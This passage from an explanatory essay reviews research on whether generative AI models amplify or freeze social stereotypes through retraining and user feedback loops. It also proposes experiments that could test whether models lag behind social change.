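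They suggest that the real pictures were already so skewed that the generated ones added little, and that Stable Diffusion's blurred faces may have hidden people's gender and age. Newer generators draw clearer faces, so they may no longer hide these traits. The experiment also provides little evidence about later portrayals, because the retrained models match pictures with text or write captions and don't draw anyone. Reusing the original captions would have limited any drift too, since many of them state who is in the picture.

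### Several rounds of retraining

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies covering 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process five times. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

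After each round, the model had to choose a real person's profession from two options. The gender gap in the table summarises how differently it performed for women and men, with 0 meaning no difference. The general score is its accuracy on a broad knowledge test where guessing would score 25%.

| Round | Gender gap, real openings | General score, real openings | Gender gap, real examples | General score, real examples |
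|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general abilities clearly decline. The first round supports this, because the gender gap rose while the general score barely moved. The evidence from later rounds is less clear. With real openings, the gap kept growing, but the general score also fell further. With real examples, the gap returned almost to its starting point, but by then the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. Over the five rounds with real openings, the share of sentence pairs in which the model favoured the stereotyped sentence fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

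When the researchers restarted from the same model each round and changed only the generated text, the gap rose immediately, then fluctuated, ending at 17.9 or 18.9. This looks more like levelling off than a self-reinforcing increase. The test measures how well a model recognises real people's professions, and its portrayals of invented people might change differently.

### Loops without retraining

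Some researchers feed a model's output back to it as a prompt, which is quicker than retraining it. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, gave Google's Gemma-2-2b-it sets of 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", and had it write new ones over three generations. They measured bias as the share of instructions that were much closer in meaning to one gender's typical occupations than to the other's. The least biased set went from 8% to 10.9%, and the most biased from 27.3% to 20.3%. The researchers infer that the model has a natural level of bias that it approaches from either side, but the two sets were still far apart when the experiment ended.

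The portrayals a model drifts towards needn't match the traditional stereotype. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), one model described a picture and another drew a new picture from the description, over and over. The people depicted shifted towards young, light-skinned women. Such a loop would reduce variety, but it wouldn't preserve an older view of society in which men predominate.

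Qiu and colleagues model mathematically a feedback loop between an AI system and its users. The AI learns from a group of people who each have some accurate evidence and also trust the AI. People don't realise that its answer partly reflects their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. If *n* people give the AI's view a weight of λ₂ and it gives each of theirs a weight of λ₁, the whole group settles on a false belief whenever *n*λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1. Better fact-checking or sources outside the loop could prevent this, but the researchers leave open how strong these effects are.

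Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of such a loop in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages tended to decline more steeply after the website hosting the conversations switched to a new model version. But over the whole period, the range narrowed for GPT-4 users and widened for GPT-3.5 users. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. It concerns the subjects people raise, not their beliefs about race or gender.

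### Portrayals that change faster than societies

Developers can change a model's portrayals much faster than a society usually changes its own. ChatGPT's hidden instruction to give different ancestries equal probability was in place in December 2023 and gone a month later. Retraining can also broaden portrayals without such instructions. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes further training of Stable Diffusion 2 with a reward for varied skin tones, and its sample pictures show a wider range than the original model's. Kattamuri and colleagues added gender-swapped versions of their instructions, such as ones about male nurses, which cut the bias of a program trained on the results by 91% on average, but by only 32% for the most biased starting set.

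Users can also ask for portrayals that don't follow the stereotype. A novelist who wants a male nurse can usually get one from a model, whereas a library of old photographs is limited to pictures that someone took. On this view, generative models make it easier to imagine a different society.

Users can ask for portrayals that differ from a model's defaults, so models don't necessarily preserve the stereotypes of the past. They may still do so in practice, because users who don't notice a default have no reason to change it, and requests that contradict a stereotype still fail more often than requests that match one. Developers can also make portrayals more or less stereotyped. When thousands of illustrators draw engineers, their habits differ and change at different times, whereas one company's adjustment affects all of its users at once. That could speed up social change or slow it down,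 depending on the adjustment.

### Observations that would settle the matter

Testing the claim about individual choices would take a long experiment in schools. Researchers could randomly give some schools a year of teaching materials with skewed generated portrayals and others the same materials with balanced ones, then record which subjects pupils choose. If portrayals limit choices, fewer girls should pick physics in the schools with skewed materials, and boys' choices should differ less between the two groups. If more girls picked physics in those schools, it would suggest that they were resisting the stereotype, as the looping effect allows. Detecting a fall from 20% to 17% in the share of girls who pick physics would take about 2,800 girls in each group, and more in practice because pupils at the same school resemble one another.

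Auditors could test for value-lock, in which models keep reproducing older social patterns after society has changed, by sending identical prompts to every new model for a decade and comparing the results with the workforce. Women are now 22% of American surgeons. If their share rose to 40% and new models still drew almost only men, that would be strong evidence of value-lock. If the portrayals kept pace with the workforce or moved ahead of it, the opposing view would be right. To test the feedback argument, that training on generated pictures makes later models more skewed, researchers would need to train several generations of image generators that differ only in the share of generated pictures in their training data, and see whether the skew keeps growing or levels off.

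Even if a model's portrayals lag behind society, they may not slow social change. Researchers could test this by comparing the beliefs of a popular system's heavy users with those of similar people who don't use it, before and after each abrupt change in the system's portrayals. If heavy users' beliefs about who does which job shifted soon after each change and stayed shifted, the portrayals would be influencing social change. If their beliefs changed in the same way as non-users' beliefs, the portrayals would matter much less than critics fear.
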